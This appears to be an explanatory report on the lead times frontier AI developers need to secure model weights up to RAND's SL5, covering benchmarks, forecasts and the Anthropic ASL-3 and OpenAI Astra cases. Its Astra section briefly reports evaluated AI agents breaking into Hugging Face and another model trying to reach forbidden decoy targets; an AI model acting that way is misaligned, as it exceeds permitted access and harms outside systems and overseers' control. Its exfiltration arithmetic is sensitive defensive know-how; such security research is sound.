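# How long frontier AI developers need to upgrade security, safeguards and safety cases

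## What a developer's lead time is and what has to be upgraded

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are among the most capable of their day. These models may acquire abilities that could do severe harm, such as giving practical help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the companies have published policies that call for stronger protection when they do. If a developer learned today that its next model needs that protection, getting it working would take anywhere from hours to years, depending on what has to change and how much of the work the company has already done.

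An upgrade's lead time is the time from the decision to make it until it works and someone has checked it. The upgrade may be to the security around the model, the safeguards that limit what the model does for its users, or the safety case, which is the argument that the whole arrangement is safe enough. A developer that can't get any of these ready in time can still stop training or withdraw the model, but that also takes time.

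### Weights, theft and safety frameworks

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on them because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

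A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, because it has no control over copies on other people's machines. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The thief can also remove any restrictions the developer trained into the model. A security upgrade made a month after the theft therefore protects only later models, so the date of an upgrade matters as much as its quality.

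Policies called safety frameworks are supposed to set that date. They tie capability thresholds to the security and safeguards that a model must have once it reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, shows that most of them describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results against those levels. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called, in May of that year, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

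Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how Google tests its models for "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds meant to warn that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. The framework recommends a degree of security for each level, using RAND's five-step scale. For models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, it recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

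These recommendations are less strict than they appear, because Google adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures. Google may also accept lower security if that matches what other companies apply to similar models. Anyone estimating its lead time must therefore first determine which upgrade, if any, the company would consider due.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how early versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a revision that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, which is weaker than an obligation to do so.

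### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its scale with the help of about thirty experts. It sorted attacks by the people, time and money behind them, then asked what a system would need to withstand each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions. The figures below describe the upper end of each class.

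| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | People | Duration | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure without access; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
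| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

An SL5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. RAND says a system at one of the lower levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. SL5 operations are also rarer. The leading cyber nations can each mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while the SL5 class covers the handful that they care about most.

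RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum, and warned readers not to treat the list as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5-class operation. Two people who disagree about how long it takes to reach SL5 may therefore be picturing different finished systems.

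### Safeguards, safety cases and task horizons

A safeguard is a measure that limits what a model does or what users can get from it. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with smaller models called classifiers, monitoring accounts, and restricting access. Safeguards depend on security, but not the reverse, because a developer's classifiers can't screen a stolen copy of the model running on a thief's computers.

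A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting and has to explain why following the framework is enough. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer needs a new safety case, even if the model hasn't changed.

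Lead time is separate from the speed at which models improve, which is usually measured using the task horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The doubling time is how long the best task horizon takes to double. If the lead time is *L* months and the doubling time is *D* months, the best horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D* during the upgrade. In a hypothetical case where the upgrade takes twelve months and the doubling time is four months, the best horizon doubles three times. Protection designed for the best model at the start would then enter service alongside models with eight times that model's horizon.

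### The stages of an upgrade

The lead time begins only when someone notices that an upgrade is needed. Under its first policy, Anthropic evaluated its models every three months, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six. On a fixed six-month schedule, a dangerous ability that appears the day after a test can go unnoticed for nearly half a year. Google uses alert thresholds to shorten this delay, and it may test more often if progress reduces its margin.

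The developer then has to decide which mitigations to use. Google reserves the right to choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold, because it says it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Waiting is sensible for a measure that a team can write in software within weeks, but if a measure needs a building, it means that construction starts after the danger has arrived. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a provision for cases where a model requires stronger safeguards that the company cannot implement immediately.

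The lead time starts when a developer decides to upgrade. The developer must then invent whatever the upgrade needs that does not yet exist. Many upgrades need no invention, but SL5 did. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that several of the required measures still needed development. Even a design that uses only known components may need more work before a contractor can build it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a hardened facility for running models. RAND says developers can build it today with proven technology, but also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping.

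Buying and building come next. This stage includes the long-lead items, which a developer must order, build or hire for years ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name physical infrastructure, personnel security programmes and supply-chain verification. Spending more shortens these lead times only up to a point, because paying twice as much does not let a company vet a guard or trace a chip's origin much faster.

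Installing is the stage at which the upgrade disrupts daily work. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included replacing standing high-privilege access to the model weights with temporary access that a colleague has to approve. The software for this may be ready long before every research team has changed its tools and habits.

The last stage is checking. Google alternates between improving safeguards and attacking them in tests, and an external release has to wait until an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. If a test fails, the work returns to an earlier stage, so a schedule with time for only one round of checking assumes the first attempt will succeed.

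The stages can overlap. RAND advised organisations that must move up several security levels within a few years to identify the slow measures at the higher levels and start them alongside the lower-level ones. The lead time is then the duration of the longest chain of dependent steps, which can be far shorter than the combined duration of all the steps.

### How one upgrade can take six months and three years

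A hypothetical developer wants to move its weights into a shielded, isolated server hall. Designing the hall takes six months. Building and equipping it takes 24 months, during which the company also vets its staff. Moving the systems in takes four months, and testing them takes two. One engineer says the upgrade takes three years, counting all 36 months. Her colleague assumes that the hall is already built and the vetted staff already employed, so he counts only the move and the tests and says it takes six months.

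Both are right, but she has given the lead time and he has given the activation time, which is the shorter time needed to switch on an upgrade whose slow parts were prepared beforehand. His figure is useful only to a company that began thirty months ago, and it holds only if the hall designed then still suits the model that will go into it. Published estimates often don't state their starting point, so anyone comparing two of them should first find out what work each one leaves out as already done.

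The gap between the two figures is also the case for spending money early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might eventually need the highest levels to identify their long-lead items and plan for them now, even if full implementation is years away. This preparation costs money even if the dangerous model never appears. It doesn't reduce the total amount of work, but it allows the company to do most of it before it is in a hurry.

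### Forecasts, targets and records

For upgrades that nobody has completed, the only evidence is expert forecasts. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that a move from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months. It is a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, which imagines very rapid AI progress. The estimate assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that are reaching superhuman skill at cybersecurity. It also depends on Dean's own definition of the levels, a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. The workshop polls he reports showed some consensus that SL5 would require more than six months and top-priority government help. Because the twelve-month estimate assumes government help, it doesn't apply to a company acting alone.

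Published targets have a great advantage over forecasts because they come from people who know their own organisation. They show what a developer considers feasible and is willing to say in public. But the developer chooses the wording and can change it. In October 2024, Anthropic described the protections it planned for its next safety tier, ASL-3, but called the descriptions non-binding and gave no completion date. It also said that many of the security measures were already in place, so outsiders can infer little from the publication date about when the work began.

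Dated records of what developers did are the strongest evidence because they describe what has already happened. In one minor example, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, so it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, but the response is more informative for anyone judging a timetable because it shows that a company that sets its own deadlines can also change them.

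Records of completed work can still be misleading. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals of its safety roadmap, 37 days after the policy that introduced such roadmaps took effect. The goals were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention, so neither added a new protection for a model. The 37 days are not a lead time either, since work may have started before the policy took effect or finished before the announcement. Records also overrepresent easy upgrades, because only finished upgrades have a completion date and developers finish the easy ones first. An average over the recorded cases will therefore be too short for the hard ones.

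## How long it takes to secure weights against criminal groups and routine state hacking

A developer at SL2 has implemented standard security measures well. It keeps its weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypts them, logs access to them and pays outsiders to try to break in. But RAND's benchmark for SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights, and it allows untracked copies on the internal network as long as every copy meets the same rules. It also does not address dishonest employees, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

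SL3 deals with those gaps, and SL4 replaces much of the software protection with hardware. The benchmarks give no durations, so the last column below is an inference from the work involved.

| Measure | At SL3 | Added at SL4 | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | A few centrally managed locations, no private copies | Physically separate setups with defined outside connections | Software, then buildings and hardware |
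| Interfaces to the weights | No direct reading of the weights | Special-purpose chips on every external connection | Software, then hardware |
| Authorisation | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | A delay, such as 24 hours, in which others can object | Software and staff habits |
| Insider-threat programme | Background checks, with screening every six months for people with access | A reliability programme like that for nuclear weapons staff | Hiring and vetting |
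| Output rate | Limits on some research interfaces | A physical limit on all connections together | Hardware |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger | About 100 people | Hiring |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Testing |

### From SL2 to SL3

A company first has to find every copy of the weights. At SL3 it keeps them in only a handful of places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for serving customers, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Researchers can no longer make copies for convenience, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve duplicating the full weights for a new data centre. Consolidating the copies is mostly software and migration work. It has to come early, because a secure interface to one copy doesn't protect the weights if another copy is on a forgotten server.

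Letting researchers work with weights they can't read is harder. RAND offers three ways to do it. The company can give them a small set of functions that its security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts an input and returns the results from the model's final layer. It can let trusted staff run any code in an environment that releases very little data. Or it can have them work in a room where the computers have no outside connections and no storage devices can enter or leave. The functions need careful review because even harmless-looking code can leak weights. For example, a function that returns one weight at a time will return all of them if someone runs it often enough.

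Many existing tools don't fit any of these arrangements. Popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally has full access to the weights. A developer therefore has to rework or replace tools its researchers use every day, which is probably the slowest software task in moving to SL3.

Developers also need to calculate output limits for their own models, because copying RAND's sample figures could leave the weights unprotected. RAND suggests, as an example, that the data leaving the environment in a year should total less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. It also suggests that each approved researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. For a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), 50 full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model. One researcher would need 83 years to take all of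 it, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the 20 months to at most two.

Two-person approval is quicker to introduce. The rule is a software setting, but closing every way around it and removing people's existing access takes longer. At SL3, nobody has permanent access. RAND proposes limiting access to 100 people for running code with limited output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. Its experts disagreed more about how many people should have access than about most things. Some insisted that weights can't be secure until that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

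Under the insider-threat programme, the company checks every employee's background, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report worrying behaviour. In a US defence study that RAND cites, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data. A company can announce these measures in a day, but the second round of screening won't happen for six months. Hiring the security team may take longer, since a company with 2,000 employees would need 100 security staff to meet the 5 per cent rule.

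### From SL3 to SL4

At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most. It keeps the weights on a physically separate system, which may be one machine or a whole data centre. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not provide this, and it ruled out any cloud arrangement without at least a separate room for the developer's machines. A developer that rents its computing power must therefore negotiate a special service or find its own building before it can finish the rest of SL4.

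Hardware also limits how much data can leave, for instance through cables with limited capacity. RAND's example is a limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year across all connections, though it says that setting the figure accurately needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes to a token, the setup could send out about 400 tokens a second, shared among all its users. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. At the sample figure, the complaint about damage seems right for any large commercial service, though the limit might be workable for a setup that serves one research team.

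Suppliers control other parts of the schedule. The SL4 benchmark includes a source-code audit of all the hardware in use, and RAND identified network cards and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the models, as particularly large gaps. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. In mid-2024, however, the GPU versions were not ready for production and did not protect against physical attack. Most developers have to wait for a chipmaker to fix this. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably also fail SL4's software review because they depend on so much outside code.

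Hiring also gets harder, because at least ten members of the team need direct experience of state-level hacking operations, in both attack and defence, and some must be able to find important software flaws that nobody else knows about. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that US clearance processes are too slow for the AI industry, which employs many technical staff who aren't US citizens. She was speaking mainly about SL5, but a company that relied on government vetting for SL4 would face the same delay.

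A company that is solidly at SL3 should probably allow years for SL4, unless it already has the building and the vetted staff.

### Where developers started from

Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have had to guess. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) put most developers between SL2 and SL3 in February 2024. He had worked on Anthropic's security team and ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5, estimated that most developers were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4 and others were much further behind.

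The two estimates were made fifteen months apart and are almost identical. They are personal judgements, and Ladish made his before RAND had published its full benchmarks, so they are too rough to show small changes. Even so, if companies could reach SL3 within a few months, most of those that wanted to would have done so between the two estimates. Either reaching SL3 takes more than a year or most companies weren't in a hurry to do it.

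According to OpenAI's own account of August 2026, the company was still defining and introducing stronger isolation for research with its frontier models more than a year after Thiergart's estimate. A developer with OpenAI's resources therefore still had substantial isolation work to do. This doesn't show the company's security level, because weights can sit behind a well-protected interface while the AI agent that uses them runs on less secure machines.

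### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which is not the same as RAND's SL3, is a useful case because its timeline has public start and end dates. Anthropic announced its first policy on September 18, 2023. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how governments and industry could improve developers' security, reports that Anthropic announced the activation of ASL-3 on May 22, 2025. That was 612 days, or about twenty months, after it announced the policy.

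Twenty months understates the lead time because the work began before the first date. Ladish recalled that in 2022 he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. Anthropic therefore took between one and two years to build a team near RAND's minimum size for SL3, and about three years to go from two part-timers to activation.

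The end date also partly reflects when the model arrived, because Anthropic activated the standard when it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic had already reported many of the measures in place in October 2024, and counting only from then gives seven months or less, which is closer to an activation time than a lead time.

Anthropic also wrote the standard and itself announced that the standard was in effect. The announcement date alone does not show that a capable outside team had tried and failed to steal the weights.

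Other developers set different security upgrades for similar dangers. Google, for instance, recommends only security level "2+" for models that could seriously help with biological weapons. Mitch and colleagues note that Google also adopted stronger security when a version of its Gemini model was approaching, but had not yet reached, the point at which it could help with damaging cyberattacks.

Anthropic's twenty-month record can't be assumed to apply to Google or OpenAI, because they may not be building the same protections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model in the "Critical" category of the company's framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further protection.

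### OpenAI's 25 days with Astra

OpenAI faced this threshold in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. It was already tightening security on its research systems because in July, AI agents it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each kind of work separately. Some work resumed under the new controls, and some needed further changes.

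On August 6, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By August 11, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was moving Astra's development into sandboxes, which are strictly isolated computing environments.

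A week later, OpenAI said it had defined the stronger requirements and started to implement them. On September 1, 25 days after announcing the hold, it judged that Astra met the Critical threshold and said it would limit access to the model's most powerful cyber features. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said a broadly available version was coming soon but would not give a date.

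The 25 days show how fast a developer can act when it treats a problem as urgent, but they don't measure how long a full upgrade takes, because some of the work dated from July and part of it was still under way on August 18. OpenAI strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring while it paused some training, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Engineers can change these largely through software and configuration. No company could build a separate server hall, audit the code in its GPUs and recruit dozens of vetted specialists in 25 days.

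Unlike an upgrade, a hold lets the company meet a new requirement overnight. The company stops whatever fails the requirement, then lets each activity resume when it complies. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which limit how long a developer is likely to keep such a hold in place.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would try to reach forbidden systems when its task was difficult. The National CIO Review reports that Astra stayed within the task, whereas another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach decoy targets in 56 per cent of comparable tests without production safeguards. The result is encouraging about Astra's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the weights are safe from theft, because thieves could copy the file without running the model.

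### What older security rules add

Other American industries have had security rules for much longer, and their experience suggests that a company's claim to have finished needs checking. The closest comparison is with defence contractors. SL3 includes the federal standard for contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", sensitive government information below the level of official secrets. At first the Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that the contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, as Mitch and colleagues describe. Some lacked multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), which RAND places at SL1.

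Health care shows how long such gaps can last. The main US law on the security of health records dates from 1996, and audits in 2016 and 2017 still found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. This comparison is too harsh on AI developers, because the law covers more than a million organisations, many of them small practices without security staff, while a frontier developer has money and expertise. But self-reporting also failed among the defence contractors, who had a strong reason to comply because they wanted government work.

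Checking security controls can itself cause delays. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has struggled to keep up with the number of companies seeking approval, and some agencies have used uncertified services instead of waiting. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP's highest tier but does not require the certificate. A developer that wants the certificate, or whose customer insists on it, has to add the wait for approval to its lead time.

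A completed check may also be poor. Researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies in the payment card industry missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. None of this evidence shows how many months an AI developer would need, but it does suggest adding time to any completion date based on the company's own word, and asking what the testers tried to do.

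### Two ways an estimate goes wrong

One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under detailed rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the list has made them secure. Someone estimating a lead time makes the same mistake if they measure progress by the number of policies adopted.

A security upgrade is finished when the company has closed the last serious gap, which may be long after it has adopted most of the measures. Suppose an attacker has ten ways to reach the weights, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the company reduces nine of them to 1 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 54 per cent. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another.

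The other mistake is to leave out external testing. At SL3, the benchmark includes an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials to act as an insider. The team attacks each independent layer of defence separately, and the whole system fails if any layer fails. If each layer had an 80 per cent chance of passing, SL3's two layers would both pass 64 per cent of the time, and SL4's four layers would all pass 41 per cent of the time.

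If each round of tests takes two months, repairs after a failure take another two, and every round has the same chance of passing, the average time to a full pass is a little over four months at SL3 and nearly eight at SL4. These inputs are invented, and a real team should get better with each round. But a schedule that ends when the company installs its last control leaves no time for testing or repairs.

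## How long it takes to secure weights against a top-priority state operation

Published estimates for reaching SL5 range from three months to five years. The shortest cover only the time to activate the protections, while the longest include inventing and building them. All are forecasts or targets, not records of completed upgrades. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. A year later, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation.

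### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

The five-year figure dates from 2024. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two of the RAND report's authors, Kevin Townsend wrote that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. His examples were hardware that decrypts the weights for use without letting them out, and separate, fully isolated networks for training and research. RAND's concluding chapter is vaguer and warns that some of the efforts "may require years". A summary of Ladish's talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also gives five years, but for research and development, so building the resulting design would take additional time.

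In April 2025, Dean forecast that the whole move from SL3 to SL5 would take about twelve months, the shortest forecast published. In his scenario, the US government steps in only after China steals the leading American company's weights in early 2027. China then reaches SL5 a few months before the United States because it has already merged its AI companies into one national project and concentrated its computing in one zone.

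Passing Dean's two-month test is also easier than withstanding an SL5-class operation that lasts for years. A longer operation requires a tighter limit on outgoing data. To stop someone copying a two-terabyte model in two months, a developer must keep the average outflow below about 380 kilobytes a second. If the thief has two years, the limit is about 32 kilobytes a second.

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said her task force wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, "ideally shorter". She thought the work needed to happen in one to two years, because human-level AI might be less than two years away. By her reckoning, the task force could meet its three-year target and still be late. The one-to-two-year figure is a deadline, and is little evidence of how fast developers can reach SL5.

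Nevo, the RAND report's first author, proposed a two-to-three-year national programme to develop the tools for protecting AI systems, with the White House coordinating several departments and agencies. He did not promise a working SL5 data centre at the end of it. If national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, he wrote, the country would still be "years away" from being able to do it.

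The task force's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer activate it within six months of choosing to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues say that keeping this option open requires starting now. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, puts activation at three to six months on an undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft doesn't make clear whether the 2028 or 2029 date includes the activation period, so a cautious planner would add six months.

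| Source | Published | Time given | What the time covers | Date implied if work began on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityWeek | 2024 | Five years | Putting the necessary measures in place | 2029 |
| Dean | April 2025 | About 12 months | SL3 to SL5 with a top-priority government effort | Around the end of 2027, in his scenario |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Three years | Creating the option of SL5 | Mid-2028 |
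| Nevo | 2025 | Two to three years | A national programme to create the option | 2027 or 2028 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Undated | Three to six months | Activation only | Depends on the decision |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Two to three years, then up to six months | Creating the option, then activation | 2028 or 2029, perhaps plus six months |

The dates are close together, but they come from a small group of people. Nevo co-wrote the RAND report and was one of the two authors interviewed for the SecurityWeek article. Thiergart co-leads the task force and is the first author of its draft. The dates are also based on work starting when each estimate appeared, so every month of delay pushes the finish back by a month. The Institute for Security and Technology expected that, on the default path, SL5 would probably not be achieved before AI systems could automate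 AI research.

Some of the necessary inventions were still missing in mid-2026. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing a device that holds the weights and lets users interact with them only through a narrow interface. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do next. Designing and building a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing, which RAND's experts had overwhelmingly favoured in 2024, ranked fourth. The ranking doesn't measure progress on either, but it suggests that a developer could not yet plan on buying them as finished products.

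### Why money cannot buy all of the time

Thiergart and colleagues limit their first draft to measures that a developer must plan years ahead, and leave most ordinary security controls to later versions. They don't give a separate duration for each measure. The order of the work is clearer than how long it takes, and that order shows where extra spending stops helping.

**Buildings.** Every computer that can reach the protected models sits in a "red zone" built to part of the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and power equipment prevents anyone from inferring the computers' activity from their electricity supply. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding to cut the power of escaping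 signals by a factor of ten billion.

Before building any of this, the company has to decide whether to guard only against theft or also against sabotage and the loss of research methods, because this determines which parts of the standard apply. It also needs a site with room for outer layers of fencing and controlled access. More money can hire more builders, but they can't usefully start until the company has settled the scope and the site. Adding the protection to an existing data centre may not save time. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based partly on interviews with experts, warns that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and sometimes can't be added later.

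**Networks.** The red zones share a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single building. As at SL4, hardware limits outgoing data. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. The company can design the network during construction but can't install it until the building is ready. It can start adapting its research tools years earlier, and probably should, because code that has always run with free access to the weights may need a complete redesign.

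**Chips.** SL5 requires accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to protect the weights even from the computers that house the chips. An accelerator must control access to its own memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. The chipmaker has to include these features before tapeout, when the final design goes to manufacturing. A customer who asks later has to wait for another chip, even if it offers to pay more. According to Thiergart and colleagues, such features take years to develop, and a customer can't gain influence over a chipmaker's plans retroactively. They found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still relied on the server's main processor to isolate memory, and that vendors did not claim their commercial products could withstand physical attack.

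A developer can avoid part of this wait. One remaining weakness is that an attacker can leak data by chaining operations that are each permitted. A chipmaker could build a check on the sequence into the chip, or the developer could allow only fixed bundles of operations that it has verified as a whole. The bundles need no help from the chipmaker, but they complicate the developer's own software and don't make an existing chip any harder to open.

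**Staff.** The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs continuous supervision by someone at that level. A shortage of vetted people therefore limits how much work can happen inside a finished building. The company must first classify its jobs and check what the law allows, since states such as California and Illinois restrict employee monitoring. Then it can collect background disclosures and interview candidates and their referees. It must screen people again every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the lowest. The draft doesn't say how long the first screening takes.

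To secure its supply chain, the company needs a list of everyone who provides its hardware, contracts that pass its security requirements down to subcontractors, and staff who inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Some components of AI data centres come from China, which IAPS considers especially risky. Nevo suggested that the government might stockpile critical AI components, as it does oil. Someone could then check the components early, which would save waiting time when they were urgently needed.

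### Which work runs in parallel

| Work | What must come first | What follows | Duration in the draft | Effect on the finish date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Choice of threats and site | Construction, shielding, inspection | "Years in advance" | Runs in parallel; can set the date |
| Chips | Agreement with the chipmaker during design | Tapeout, manufacture, testing of samples | "Years" | Runs in parallel; can set the date |
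| Staff | Job levels and legal checks | Screening, hiring, training | None | Runs in parallel; sets the date only if vetting is very slow |
| Suppliers | List of suppliers and critical parts | Contracts, then inspection of each delivery | None | Starts in parallel; adds inspection time to each delivery |
| Networks | Design and adapted tools | Installation once the building and chips are ready | None | Design runs in parallel; installation adds to the date |
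| Activation | All of the above | Moving the weights and work across, final tests | Six months | Comes last and adds to the date |

The last column is an inference from the order of the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, the building takes 30 months, the chips 36, vetting 18, installation four and activation six. Installation can't begin until the chips arrive in month 36, so the company finishes in month 46. Spending another billion dollars to complete the building six months sooner wouldn't change that date, because the chips would still arrive in month 36. The company could finish in month 40 by accepting existing chips and relying on verified bundles of operations, but it would have weaker protection against anyone who got hold of the hardware.

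### Activating SL5 within six months

The task force's plan is to do the slow work early and leave the final step until a developer needs it. Both the task force and Nevo call this "optionality". The draft doesn't list the tasks that fill the six months. If the building, chips and vetted staff are ready, the remaining work is presumably to move the weights into the enclaves and the researchers' work onto the isolated network, then test the result.

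Testing could easily use up the whole period. RAND's benchmark for SL5 has eight independent layers of defence, twice as many as for SL4. With the same invented inputs as for SL3 and SL4, all eight layers would pass in only 17 per cent of test rounds, and a full pass would take almost 22 months on average. Activation could take six months only if an outside team had already attacked the system while it held a less valuable model, and the company had repaired the defences the team broke.

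Nevo's proposal includes such a rehearsal. After a feasibility study, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would support small pilot facilities that run models but don't do their main training. Staff could practise there and engineers could solve design problems before full-scale construction, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. In the meantime, the pilots could also serve government customers and, in an emergency, host a model whose importance became clear only after training.

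An emergency SL5 facility is no help if a state has already copied the weights during training. A developer that wants SL5 for the whole life of a dangerous model must therefore order activation at least six months before training produces weights worth stealing. It has to act on a forecast of the model's capabilities, and may severely disrupt its research for a model that turns out to be less capable than expected.

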